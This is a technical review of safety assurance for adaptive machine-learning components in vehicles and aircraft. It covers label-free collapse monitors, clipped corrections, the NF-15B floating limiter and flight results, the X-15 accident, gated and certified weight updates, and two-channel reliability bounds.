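Adaptation can also make a change harder to detect from the adapted model's errors. Within 960 steps of a sustained change, a detector monitoring the frozen model's errors raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs, while one monitoring the adapted model's errors raised no alarms. Neither raised an alarm in the matching runs without a change. This suggests keeping the frozen model running in shadow mode to detect changes, even if its outputs are too poor to use.

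Such a sensor doesn't show whether the adapted model is performing well. On four of the five data streams, the adapter's error after the change was 0.16 to 0.73 times the frozen model's. On the weather stream, it was 2 to 323 times the frozen model's. Han and colleagues also eventually received the true values, which are not available in label-free perception.

Responding to an alarm can do damage. In the weather data, a brief disturbance triggered a partial reset of the adapter, and its errors then grew without limit for two of the three forecasting models. In tests where true values arrived immediately, removing the reset from the response reduced runaway failures from 60 to 1 in 450 runs.

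### Entropy and concentration

Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, monitor the entropy of each prediction. They convert it into a number u between 0 and 1, the share of entropies on source data that lie below it. If nothing has changed, u is spread evenly over that range. The monitor starts with one unit of toy money and bets against this:

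Sⱼ = Sⱼ₋₁ × (1 + cⱼ(uⱼ − 0.5)).

Here Sⱼ is the money after image j, and cⱼ is a stake between −2 and 2 that the monitor sets before it processes the image. If u is uniform and the images are independent, every bet is fair, so Sⱼ is a *betting martingale* and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A collapse drives u towards zero, so a monitor already staking −2 would double its money with each image and pass 20, the level for α = 0.05, after five images. In practice it takes longer because the monitor has to learn which way to bet.

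Since entropy also falls when adaptation succeeds, Bar and colleagues also change how the model adapts. They adjust it until its entropies match those on source data, instead of minimising them. In a toy example with two classes and no shift, entropy minimisation pushed the classifier towards always predicting the same class, while entropy matching left it nearly unchanged. But matching also removes the signal the monitor relies on, and a model with the right distribution of entropies can still give wrong answers.

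Simpler rules reset the model when a monitored value crosses a threshold. SAR, an entropy-minimising method that skips unreliable images, resets when its moving average of entropy drops below 0.2. According to *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026), SAR's accuracy fell to 13.9% on one type of corruption without triggering a reset. On a stream of successive corruptions, it reset about 9,000 times per run, each time to a saved copy that was already degraded.

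Lim and colleagues instead average the model's raw scores over a whole batch and convert the result into class probabilities. They treat unusual concentration on a few classes, compared with its running average, as a sign of collapse. This suits benchmarks that mix many classes in each batch. On a long straight road, though, the lane markings stay in the same few cells of the image for minutes, so concentrated predictions are normal even when the model has not collapsed.

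*Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting* (2026) erases parts of each image and measures how sharply the entropy changes, on the assumption that a collapsing model relies on brittle cues. It resets the model when this sensitivity drifts above its best value so far. The paper calls the link between sensitivity and collapse an "empirically supported heuristic" and does not prove it.

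### Disagreement between models

Another approach estimates accuracy directly. *AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) runs the adapted model ten more times on each batch with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. It estimates the error rate as the share of answers that differ from the full model's. A theorem supports this estimate for well-calibrated models, but a collapsed model gives the same answer every time, so its estimated error rate would be close to zero.

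To correct for that, Lee and colleagues multiply the disagreement D by a factor that grows as predictions concentrate:

estimated error = D × (E/E<sub>max</sub>)<sup>−3</sup>,

where E is the entropy of the batch's average prediction and E<sub>max</sub> is its largest possible value. If E falls to a tenth of the maximum, the factor is 1,000, so a disagreement of 0.1% becomes an estimated error of 100%. No factor can correct a disagreement of exactly zero. In the tests the correction still worked well, and for a *Tent* model that had failed on a 100-class stream, the estimates were off by 5.9 points on average.

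Across six adaptation methods, the estimates were off by 5 to 10 points on average, depending on the benchmark, and by about 20 points in the worst cases. That is accurate enough to recognise a collapsed model but too coarse for a five-point tolerance. Lee and colleagues also used the estimates to decide when to reset. This raised accuracy by 37 points for Tent and 49 for EATA, but lowered it by 5 to 6 points for three methods that didn't need resets.

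Comparing the adapted model with the source model gives similar results. Lee and colleagues tested a baseline that uses the agreement between the two models on deliberately perturbed images. Its average error was 15 to 20 points on streams of successive corruptions. The error was at most 2 points for an EATA model that had failed, but much larger when adaptation had succeeded, because successful adaptation also makes the models disagree. The comparison means little on the hardest corruptions, where the source model is almost always wrong. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* therefore stops using agreement to filter its updates as the source model becomes less certain.

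*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) comes closest to guaranteeing both few false alarms under harmless shifts and reliable detection of harmful ones. Its disagreement-based monitor provably achieves both if certain assumptions hold. According to the paper, detection rates varied noticeably between runs, and the method needs careful tuning. An assurance case would have to show that the assumptions hold for a model that keeps changing and runs on unlabelled data.

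### Unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can check whether the inputs look familiar without using the adapting component's outputs. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman et al., 2020) studied this approach in video streaming, where a learned controller selects the picture quality. When the controller's decisions seem unreliable, the system defaults to a safer policy. Novelty detection and uncertainty about future reward were both promising triggers for this switch. Uncertainty about which action to take did much worse, so perception monitors that rely on a classifier's uncertainty about its answer may also do poorly.

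A frozen novelty detector has the advantage that adaptation can't change it. But it would raise an alarm throughout any fog, which is when adaptation is supposed to help. It would also miss a model that collapses in ordinary weather. It is better suited to identifying untested conditions than to judging how well adaptation is working.

### Images with known answers

The stored labelled images can also be used to test the model directly. Lee and colleagues include this as a baseline, using accuracy on held-out source images to estimate current accuracy. On the 100-class stream, the estimate was within 1.7 points for EATA, which had failed, but off by 38 points for SAR and 46 for CoTTA, which had not. SAR and CoTTA were far more accurate on clean source images than on the corrupted images in the stream. The test can therefore detect damage to the model, but it provides almost no information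 about input conditions such as weather.

Testing on stored labelled images can detect collapse very quickly. Suppose a classifier processes one randomly chosen stored image alongside each camera frame, without adapting to it, and the monitor raises an alarm after eight wrong answers in a row. A collapsed model that is wrong 99.9% of the time has a 99.2% chance of failing the first eight images, which take 0.27 seconds at 30 frames a second. A healthy model with a 10% error rate would trigger a false alarm about once in 1,000 hours. The detection delay doesn't grow with the length of the drive, and the designer can make the samples independent by controlling the random draw.

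This calculation bounds both missed detections and false alarms, but only for failures that affect the stored images, so a model that has gone wrong only on fog would pass. The model also has to process the stored image with the same normalisation statistics as the live ones, or the test would skip part of what adaptation has changed. The extra prediction for every frame may be too much for a small chip.

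The idea has some experimental support. *The Batch Size Can Be One* replaced SAR's entropy threshold with a detector that re-classifies a class-balanced bank of samples. On the distortion where SAR had collapsed undetected, the new detector reset the model once and recovered seven points of accuracy. On the stream of successive corruptions, the detector's three resets per run gave better accuracy than eleven on a fixed schedule.

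| Signal | Detects | Misses | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty bound (Schirmer and colleagues) | Average error well above the source model's original error | Confident mistakes; sudden failures after a long good record | Limits false alarms, for independent data and under an assumption that only labels can check |
| Betting on entropy (Bar and colleagues) | Any change in how confident the model is | Wrong answers given with normal confidence | Limits false alarms about a change in entropy, for independent data |
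| Entropy and concentration thresholds (Lim and colleagues and others) | Many collapses | Failures that leave the chosen number on the safe side | None |
| Dropout disagreement (Lee and colleagues) | Large falls in accuracy | Changes of a few points; a collapse with no disagreement at all | Accuracy estimate is valid only under calibration assumptions |
| Disagreement with the source model | That adaptation has changed the answers | Which model is right; errors that both models make | None for a plain comparison |
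| Novelty of the input (Rotman and colleagues) | Unfamiliar conditions | Collapse in familiar conditions; whether adaptation is helping | None on the adapted model's errors |
| Stored labelled images | Damage that also affects source images, including collapse within a second | Errors confined to the new conditions | Can limit both false alarms and missed detections, but only for errors on source data |

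## Limiting what adaptation can change

A monitor that works without labels may miss a harmful update or detect it minutes late. Designers can reduce the damage by limiting how much the adapting component can influence the command or which new weights can be deployed.

### Clipping the correction

The simplest restriction is *limited authority*. A fixed controller drives the system, and the adapting component only adds a correction, which fixed software clips to the range from −L to L:

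command = u<sub>fixed</sub> + max(−L, min(L, u<sub>adapt</sub>)).

The safety argument can then treat the correction as a disturbance of at most L. Like the switching rule, the argument does not depend on which weights produced the correction.

Suppose a rover follows the centre line of a path and must stay within 0.5 m of it. The fixed controller gives it a sideways acceleration of −4y − 4v, where y is its distance from the line in metres and v is its sideways speed in m/s. The path also slopes, which pushes the rover downhill at up to 1.2 m/s². If the slope and the correction together never push harder than P, a rover that starts at rest on the line never strays more than P/4 from it, however the push varies. (Its response to a brief push is t·e<sup>−2t</sup>, which is never negative and has an area of 1/4.)

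On the steepest slope, the choice of L gives these results.

| L (m/s²) | Offset with the best correction | Largest offset with the worst correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no adaptation) | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| 0.4 | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| 0.8 | 0.10 m | 0.50 m |
| 1.2 | 0 m | 0.60 m |

The largest safe value of L is therefore 0.8. With this limit, even a perfect adapting component leaves the rover 0.10 m off the line, because cancelling the slope completely would take L = 1.2. A wrong correction of that size could push the rover off the path.

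The accelerations from the slope and the correction can total at most 2 m/s², so the designer can allow less adaptation on steeper slopes, where the system needs it more. At 1.6 m/s², L can be at most 0.4 m/s², and the best correction reduces the offset only from 0.40 m to 0.30 m.

With a monitor, this limit can be higher. If the monitor always removed a wrong correction within half a second and then let the rover settle, L could be about 2.2. After a wrong correction, the rover would drift from its steady 0.30 m offset to just under 0.50 m and then return. An L of 2.2 is enough to cancel the slope, but safety would then depend on the monitor detecting wrong corrections in time, whereas L = 0.8 is safe without a monitor.

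The shape of the clamp also matters slightly. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish hard clamps, like the one above, from smooth ones such as tanh(u). A smooth clamp has no sharp corner, but it shrinks even corrections within the limits. With limits of ±1, tanh reduces a requested correction of 1 to 0.76.

Clipping doesn't stop the component from learning the wrong thing. On the 1.2 m/s² slope with L = 0.8, some error always remains, so the component may keep increasing its request, say to 5. When the slope ends, the request has to fall from 5 to below 0.8 before the output changes, and until then the rover gets a push of 0.8 in the wrong direction. The usual remedy is to stop learning while the output is at its limit.

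### The F-15's moving limiter

NASA flew a controller of this kind, meant to keep a damaged aircraft flyable, on a heavily modified F-15 fighter (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009, *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*). A fixed controller was designed to make the aircraft respond like a reference model, an idealised aircraft with good handling. Three neural networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, learned from the remaining difference between the aircraft's response and the model's, and added corrections.

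These networks were tiny by current standards. The pitch network was a weighted sum of seven inputs, including the pilot's commands, the pitch error and the angle of attack. The software updated the weights 80 times a second to reduce a measured error, which a lane detector without labels doesn't have.

Bosworth's *F-15 IFCS* calls the design a "Limited Authority System". The learning ran on a single processor with no backup, while the limiter and the fixed control laws ran on four redundant channels. The team worried most about a "hardover", in which a faulty network command drives a control surface rapidly to one side and holds it there.

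Their first monitor switched back to the conventional control laws when any flight measurement left a permitted range, such as −4 to 12 degrees for angle of attack. It did not check whether the aircraft could stay within those ranges. The pilots had asked that a disengagement add no more than 2 g vertically and 0.5 g sideways. When the team inserted a pitch hardover, the monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. After a roll hardover, the monitor never triggered because the sideways acceleration stayed just inside its limit.

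A small fixed L would also have been a poor choice, because a damaged aircraft may need the full movement of its remaining control surfaces. The team instead built a "floating limiter", which restricts how long a correction can keep moving in one direction:

1. A window surrounds the network's command. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as the control surfaces can move.
2. The window follows the command, but only slowly.
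3. If the command keeps moving one way, it reaches the edge of the window. The limiter holds it there and tells the network to stop learning.
4. If this lasts longer than 0.10 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the aircraft reverts to the conventional control laws. It also reverts if the command leaves a wider fixed range.

In the same pitch test, the peak fell from about 10.5 g to about 2.3 g. The team then simulated demanding manoeuvres, inserting a hardover at a different half-second point in each run, so a 20-second manoeuvre required 40 runs. If any run put more than 80% of the design limit load on the airframe, they did not fly that condition unless further analysis cleared it. In one simulation with a disturbed canard (a small wing ahead of the main one), a hardover produced about 2.5 g with the limiter and 11 g without it. Without the limiter, the load on the forward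 fuselage was more than twice the design limit.

The limiter also restricted the pilot, who could not pull the stick back faster than the window drifted. In a few simulations, the limiter disengaged the network almost as soon as the network came on.

The limiter's settings depended on the type and size of the failure, which is a more serious weakness for an assurance case. For a tail surface locked in its normal position, the pitch window drifted 50 times as fast during the three-second transition as at engagement, and 90 times as fast afterwards. The team could choose these settings because it injected the failures itself. After real damage, either something would first have to identify the failure, or the settings would have to cover every kind of failure.

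### Flight results

One set of flights froze the left stabilator, one of the two moving tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. Pulling the stick back then caused more roll than pitch. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, report how two pilots rated the aircraft while holding a precise position in formation. Both pilots gave the undamaged aircraft a 2 on the Cooper–Harper scale, where 1 is best and 10 is worst.

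| Stabilator position | Pilot A, no adaptation | Pilot A, adaptation | Pilot B, no adaptation | Pilot B, adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (trim) position | 5, then 3 on a later date | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2° from trim | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4° from trim | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The adaptation gave no consistent improvement. In one of Pilot A's flights it reduced the unwanted roll by about 30%, and he said the aircraft felt less sluggish. But in two of Pilot B's flights, the aircraft developed a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses sustain each other. Pilot A's improved rating without adaptation suggests the pilots were learning to fly the damaged aircraft by themselves.

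Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation mainly to one weight that the pitch network had learned. A weight in the roll network could have offset it by moving to −0.50, but stayed at −0.15 because a dead zone, meant to prevent overlearning, kept the network from learning from small errors. The team had set each dead zone at 120% of the errors seen in moderately aggressive simulated flying, and the roll errors during the oscillation never exceeded that threshold.

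The limits on the weights may also have kept the aircraft from tracking the reference model more closely, since one pitch weight reached its limit of −0.5.

The pilot-induced oscillation also shows that the rover example assumed everything except the correction was fixed. An F-15 pilot is part of the control loop and changes how he flies in response to the correction, so a bound on the correction alone doesn't bound the combined effect of the pilot and the correction.

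In the second set of flights, a change to how the canards responded to angle of attack made the aircraft less stable. In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth measured phase margin, an angle that represents how much extra delay the control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable, so a larger margin is safer.

| Canard setting (more negative is less stable) | Phase margin, no adaptation | Phase margin, adaptation |
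|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 47.3° | 47.1° |
| −1.00 | 41.3° | 47.3° |
| −1.25 | 27.6° | 41.3° |
| −1.50 | 17.4° | 46.3° |

Here, adaptation clearly helped, especially when the aircraft was least stable. But when the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre at the −1.50 setting, the weights kept changing, and one reached its limit. The aircraft then followed the reference model more closely, but with a smaller stability margin at high frequencies. Bosworth warns that further change in this direction could eventually excite vibrations in the airframe.

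The network could improve accuracy at the expense of stability because it learned from tracking error and had no measurement of the stability margin. Larson and colleagues cite a Lyapunov proof that the errors and weights remain bounded, but bounded weights can still keep drifting, and the bound may be too large for the airframe.

According to Bosworth's summary of the project, the only safety disengagements in flight came from very aggressive pilot inputs. The flights therefore show that the limiter seldom interfered with a working network. The evidence that it can contain a runaway network comes from simulation, although Larson and colleagues found that their simulator matched the recorded flights well. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, describes a follow-on project that tried to improve the adaptation.

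### The X-15 accident

NASA had flown a self-adjusting controller four decades earlier on the X-15, an experimental aircraft. On 15 November 1967, the third X-15 went out of control at 230,000 feet and nearly Mach 5, then broke up, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. According to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, that aircraft was the only X-15 with an adaptive flight control system. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call the crash the only aerospace accident to have killed crew aboard a vehicle with such a system.

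Accounts differ on how much the controller was to blame. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky focus on the controller in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. They used a detailed model of the aircraft to reproduce its abnormal behaviour, then designed a replacement controller that they describe as provably correct. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* says only that the controller "contributed to" the accident, and traces the start to an electrical anomaly that spread from an experimental payload to the guidance and control systems.

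The crash also had human and organisational causes. Management had not required environmental testing of experimental equipment before installation, and neither the aircraft's systems nor ground control alerted the pilot to possible control problems. Dennehy and colleagues did their review 47 years after the crash, partly to settle "lingering questions" about how the aircraft's systems had failed.

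The accident is therefore poor evidence that adaptation alone can destroy an aircraft. It is better evidence that a safety proof must allow for faults elsewhere in the system, because a controller with a sound adaptation rule can still fail if such a fault corrupts its signals. The F-15's separate computers would protect the limiter from a failed learning processor, but not from an electrical fault that affected both. Despite the accident, NASA later borrowed from the X-15's design when planning an adaptive controller for its Space Launch System rocket.

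### Testing new weights before using them

Clipping works for commands because a small change in a command has a small effect. The same is true of some perception outputs. A system could allow the adapted lane detector to place a marking at most 20 cm from where the source model places it. But if fog causes the source model to misplace the marking by a metre, at least 80 cm of the error remains. Clipping makes little sense for a classifier, because there is no small step from "pedestrian" to "empty road". The restriction then has to apply to the weights.

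A *gated update* keeps new weights out of service until they have passed fixed tests. One model handles the live images with its weights frozen, while a copy adapts to the same images in shadow mode. From time to time the system freezes the copy and tests it on stored labelled images. If the copy passes, it replaces the live model. Otherwise, adaptation restarts from the last version that passed. Neural Simplex is similar in that it retrains its controller only while the fallback is in control.

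The gate has to be strict because it tests many candidates. Suppose an error rate of 5% or more is unacceptable, and the chance of accepting any such candidate among 1,000 must stay below 1%. Each bad candidate can then have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing. Requiring candidates to classify 225 random images without a mistake meets this limit, because 0.95<sup>225</sup> is just under 0.00001. But a good candidate with a 1% error rate would pass only about one time in ten.

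A longer test solves this. If the test uses 1,000 images and allows up to 20 mistakes, a version with a 5% error rate still has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing, while one with a 1% error rate passes more than 99% of the time. If the lane detector's computer tested one stored image per camera frame, each test would take 33 seconds. The car would then use at most 109 versions an hour instead of 108,000, and each would have its own test record.

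This could be a reasonable tradeoff in fog that thickens over several minutes, but not when a car enters a tunnel. The processor would also have to run the live model, the adapting copy and the test at the same time.

The calculation assumes that the stored images do not influence the candidates. Adaptation without labels never trains on these images, but each candidate starts from a version that passed the test on them, so over time the gate can select for versions that happen to do well on these images. Drawing each test from a large pool reduces the problem.

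A gate can keep a collapsed model out of service if the collapse also affects the model's results on the stored images. Like a monitor that uses stored images, the gate would miss a version that fails only in fog, unless the developers had already collected and labelled images of similar fog.

### Proving that a range of weights is safe

A gate tests each version separately, but full retesting after each update is often too slow or expensive, and the original data may no longer be available. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) instead proves in advance that every version within some range of weights meets a requirement.

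For example, a classifier with two weights computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and reports a lane marking if the score is positive. The source weights are 2 and −1, so an image of a marking with features (1, 0.5) scores 1.5. If an update can move each weight by at most r, the score can fall by at most r(1 + 0.5) = 1.5r. The answer stays correct after any such update as long as r is below 1.

The full method does this for a whole network:

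1. Give each weight a lower and an upper limit. Together these limits form a box around the source weights.
2. For each of a set of labelled images, calculate the range of scores that the weights in the box could produce.
3. Count an image as certified only if the lowest possible score for the right class beats the highest possible score for every other class.
4. Enlarge the box while enough images remain certified.
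5. After every later update, clip each weight back to its limits.

Most of the computation happens before deployment. Clipping in service takes almost no time, so it could run between two camera frames. The guarantee holds for any update rule and any data, so it would cover entropy minimisation, provided the box includes everything that adaptation changes. For a method such as *Tent*, that includes the means and spreads it recalculates from live images.

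Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certify a minimum accuracy on the original task. Because they estimate it from a sample, they subtract a statistical margin. By their formula, the margin is 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 images at 95% confidence, so a measured minimum of 90% supports a claim of 86.1%.

The certified networks were small. In the tests on handwritten digits, the method certified a whole network with two convolutional layers of eight channels each and one dense layer. For ResNet-18, a standard image network, and for several large language-embedding models, it kept the main network frozen and certified only the small classifier on top. On the digits, calculating the box took about 13 seconds. Training on two tasks with the method took 43 seconds in total, compared with 16 for ordinary training.

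Depth is the main obstacle because the bounds, though valid, become looser with every layer. The method treats the ranges in each layer as independent, so it allows for combinations that no single set of weights could produce. To keep enough images certified, the box has to be very narrow in the early layers, which effectively freezes them. This makes the method a poor fit for *Tent*, which adjusts normalisation layers throughout the network.

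The box can also leave too little room to learn. In one digit experiment, a network restricted to a plain certified box reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. Freezing the weights that mattered most for the first task raised this to 39% at best. Using some data from the second task to decide which weights needed room to move raised it to 73%. A designer can shape the box this way only for a shift they can roughly predict. All of these experiments used labelled data for the new task, so they don't show how well label-free adaptation would work inside a box.

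*SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the same method to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. It starts from a safe controller, collects examples of safe behaviour and computes a certified box from them. While the controller learns a new task, the method clips every update back into the box, which guarantees that the controller remains safe on the original task.

### Reusing an old proof

Another option is to leave the weights unconstrained and check whether an earlier proof still holds after they change. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) examines this for automated-driving networks that engineers fine-tune with a very small learning rate, such as 0.001, so that the weights barely change.

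For each layer i, the original proof supplies a set Sᵢ that contains every output the layer can produce for the permitted inputs. The last set contains nothing that violates the safety property. To check the new network, engineers pass Sᵢ₋₁ through the new version of layer i and test whether the result lies inside Sᵢ. If this holds at every layer, the old proof also covers the new network.

For example, the old proof may allow a neuron's output to range from 0 to 4. If the calculated range after fine-tuning is 0 to 3.9, or still 0 to 4, that part of the proof still holds. If the calculated range becomes 0 to 4.2, the check fails, though the network may still be safe. A more precise calculation might show that the true maximum is below 4. Each check involves only one layer, so it is much easier than analysing the whole network again.

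This suits occasional fine-tuning better than continual adaptation. Each update may be tiny, but a lane detector makes so many that they can add up. The check would have to succeed for every update, and because normalisation layers occur throughout the network, most of the proof would need rechecking. As a compromise, the gate could run the check only when a new version is about to enter service.

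### Inputs outside the proof

All of these proofs apply only to particular inputs. In the two-weight example, r = 0.9 is within the certified limit. If fog changes the features of the same lane marking from (1, 0.5) to (0.6, 1), the source model still detects it, with a score of 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. But adaptation can move the weights to 1.1 and −1.9, which is inside the box. The clear image then scores 1.1 − 0.95 = 0.15, which is still correct, as the proof guarantees. The foggy image scores 0.66 − 1.9 = −1.24, so the adapted model misses the marking.

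An update made the model worse in the conditions it was adapting to, even though the proof is valid and clipping worked. To protect this foggy image as well, the designer would have to keep r below 0.125 and would need the image and its label in advance. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues extend their guarantee to later tasks in the same way, by computing a box for each task from labelled data and keeping only the weights that lie in all the boxes. Each new condition therefore needs labels and leaves less room for further adaptation.

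A certified box would still be useful once a car drives out of the fog, because whatever the model learned there, its accuracy on clear roads like those in the original data could not have fallen below the certified minimum. While the car is in the fog, its safety has to depend on something else, such as a lower speed or a braking manoeuvre that doesn't use the camera.

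## The assurance argument and its probabilities

Once adaptation has replaced the source model, that model's test record can no longer support an assurance case. The developers of an adapting rover have to argue from the parts that stay fixed, and their case needs five claims:

1. From every state in the recoverable region, the frozen fallback keeps the rover safe.
2. The safety monitor hands over before the rover leaves that region.
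3. The adapting component cannot change the monitor, the switch, the fallback or the information they use.
4. Handovers are rare enough, given how often the fallback itself fails.
5. If the road, the brakes or the sensors depart from the assumed conditions, the system detects it in time to respond.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) sets out a similar argument for systems with monitors. Its "guards" must detect when the system may leave its permitted envelope, and a recovery action must then bring it back. In the worked example, only a sensor contains machine learning. The guards contain none because they need more assurance than the sensor does, and machine learning might make them impossible to verify.

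Some of the five claims hold whatever the adapting component becomes, and others don't.

| Claim | Control, with a fixed controller as fallback | Perception, with the source model as fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safe fallback | Holds for any component | Nobody can compute a region in which the source model is right |
| 2. Timely handover | Holds for any command within the physical limits | Depends on the component, since confident mistakes may raise no alarm |
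| 3. Isolation | Holds for any component if the hardware and software enforce it | Fails if the monitor relies on the component's own confidence |
| 4. Rare handovers | Depends on the component, unless something enforces a limit | Depends on the component, unless something enforces a limit |
| 5. Detecting changed conditions | Holds for any component if the detector uses separate sensors and fixed software | Separate, fixed detectors can recognise unfamiliar images but not wrong answers |

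For control, the induction proof covers claims 1 and 2 if its model of the plant is right. Claim 5 concerns whether that model is right. It doesn't depend on the adapting component, but it may still be the hardest claim to support, as the rover on the wet road showed.

### A channel that may be perfect

To quantify such an argument, assessors need a way to calculate the reliability of a system that combines a complex part that sometimes fails with a simple part that probably never does. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) developed one in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, after Littlewood's work on the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Sizewell B has two protection systems, and either can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code and had to have a failure probability of at most 10⁻³ per demand, where a demand is an occasion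 when the reactor needs to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

Multiplying the failure probabilities of the two systems can underestimate how often both fail, because experiments have shown that separately developed programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. If two programs each fail on one demand in 1,000, and they fail on the same demands, the pair also fails on one in 1,000 rather than the one in a million that multiplying gives.

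Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking a different question about the simpler channel. Instead of its failure probability, they use the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p<sub>A</sub> be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p<sub>B</sub> the probability that B is imperfect. The argument then runs as follows:

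1. If A handles the demand, the system is safe.
2. If B is perfect, the system is also safe.
3. A system failure therefore requires A to fail and B to be imperfect.
4. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails every time A does.
5. B either has a fault or doesn't, whatever the current demand. Given p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub>, A's failure on this demand therefore says nothing about whether B is imperfect, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

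The result is

probability of system failure per demand ≤ p<sub>A</sub> × p<sub>B</sub>.

Suppose the adapting component has a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand, estimated from tests, and assessors judge that there is a 10⁻³ chance of a fault in the monitor or fallback. The probability that the system fails on a demand is then at most the product of the two, 10⁻⁷.

Once the lane detector adapts, the evidence for a p<sub>A</sub> of 10⁻⁴ no longer applies. Demonstrating that figure again with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 test demands without a failure, far more than anyone could run between two updates. A collapsed version could fail on every demand, so without evidence about the current version, the only defensible value of p<sub>A</sub> is 1. The bound then rises to 10⁻³, and the claim depends entirely on the monitor and fallback.

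This 10⁻³ is the probability that B has a design fault, not the rate at which it fails. A perfect channel never fails, so the chance that a design fault in B ever causes an accident is also at most 10⁻³, however many demands there are. But every car of the same model has the same B, so 10⁻³ is not the fraction of cars that are faulty. If a manufacturer sells a million cars of one model, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they all have such a fault, and otherwise none does.

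### What the bound requires

Assessors don't know p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub> exactly, and their doubts about the two may be connected. If A fails in testing because the developers misunderstood a requirement, B may contain the same misunderstanding. Littlewood and Rushby put all such doubts into a separate term C, which gives a bound of approximately

C + P<sub>A</sub> × P<sub>B</sub>,

where the capitals stand for the assessors' best estimates. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, the limit that British nuclear assessors recommend for claims about shared causes.

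| Evidence for the component | P<sub>A</sub> | P<sub>B</sub> | Product | Bound with C = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full test record for a fixed version | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Each version shown to fail on at most 5% of demands | 0.05 | 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| None | 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 1.01 × 10⁻³ |
| None, but a better-verified monitor and fallback | 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

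C is a hundred times larger than the product, 10⁻⁷, so losing the component's test record worsens the final claim by a factor of about 100, not 10,000. Even weak evidence about each version helps a lot, and a gate that tests new versions before they enter service could supply it, though only for the conditions it tests.

A low value of P<sub>B</sub> also needs supporting evidence. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a simple channel with extensive formal analysis. A single failure in the final testing refutes the claim of perfection, and the developers must then replace the whole channel. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the reasoning to a "quasi-perfect" channel in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

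Another method, which Littlewood and Rushby credit to Littlewood and Povyakalo, uses confidence levels and does not assume that the doubts are independent. An assessor who is 95% confident that A's failure probability is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 10⁻⁴, can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. The method multiplies the two bounds and adds the two doubts, 5% and 10%. If A is an adapting component, the assessor is certain only that its failure probability is at most 1, and so can be 90% confident that the system's is below 10⁻⁴.

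This argument does not hold if the monitor checks the wrong property. Littlewood and Rushby apply perfection only to the software that checks the property. How well the property matches the danger varies from one demand to another, so assessors have to measure that match as a reliability. The rover's monitor compares stopping distance with the distance to the obstacle, which matches the danger closely on a road with known grip. A perception model's monitor might check the model's uncertainty, which is a poor match because the model can be confident and wrong. Fog that misleads the model can then mislead the monitor on the same images, creating the dependence between failures that the bound was meant to avoid.

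### Needless handovers

The bound covers only failures to act. A channel that shut down the reactor every minute would satisfy it completely. Littlewood and Rushby therefore calculate needless activations separately, and they do so for an arrangement close to Simplex, in which a complex channel runs all the time and a simple monitor raises alarms:

- missed failures per hour ≤ M₁ + F<sub>A</sub> × P<sub>B1</sub>
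- needless alarms per hour ≤ M₂ + F<sub>B2</sub> × P<sub>B2</sub>

F<sub>A</sub> is how often the complex channel violates a safety requirement, and P<sub>B1</sub> is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss a violation. P<sub>B2</sub> is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could cause needless alarms, and F<sub>B2</sub> is how often it would raise them if it had such a fault. M₁ and M₂ cover failures of parts that the two channels share.

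If tests give an F<sub>B2</sub> of 10⁻³ per hour and assessors estimate P<sub>B2</sub> at 10⁻³, the monitor raises at most one needless alarm per million hours, not counting M₂. The total risk is the sum of each failure rate multiplied by the harm from that kind of failure, so a monitor that brakes hard on a motorway needs a much lower rate of needless alarms than one that switches on a warning light.

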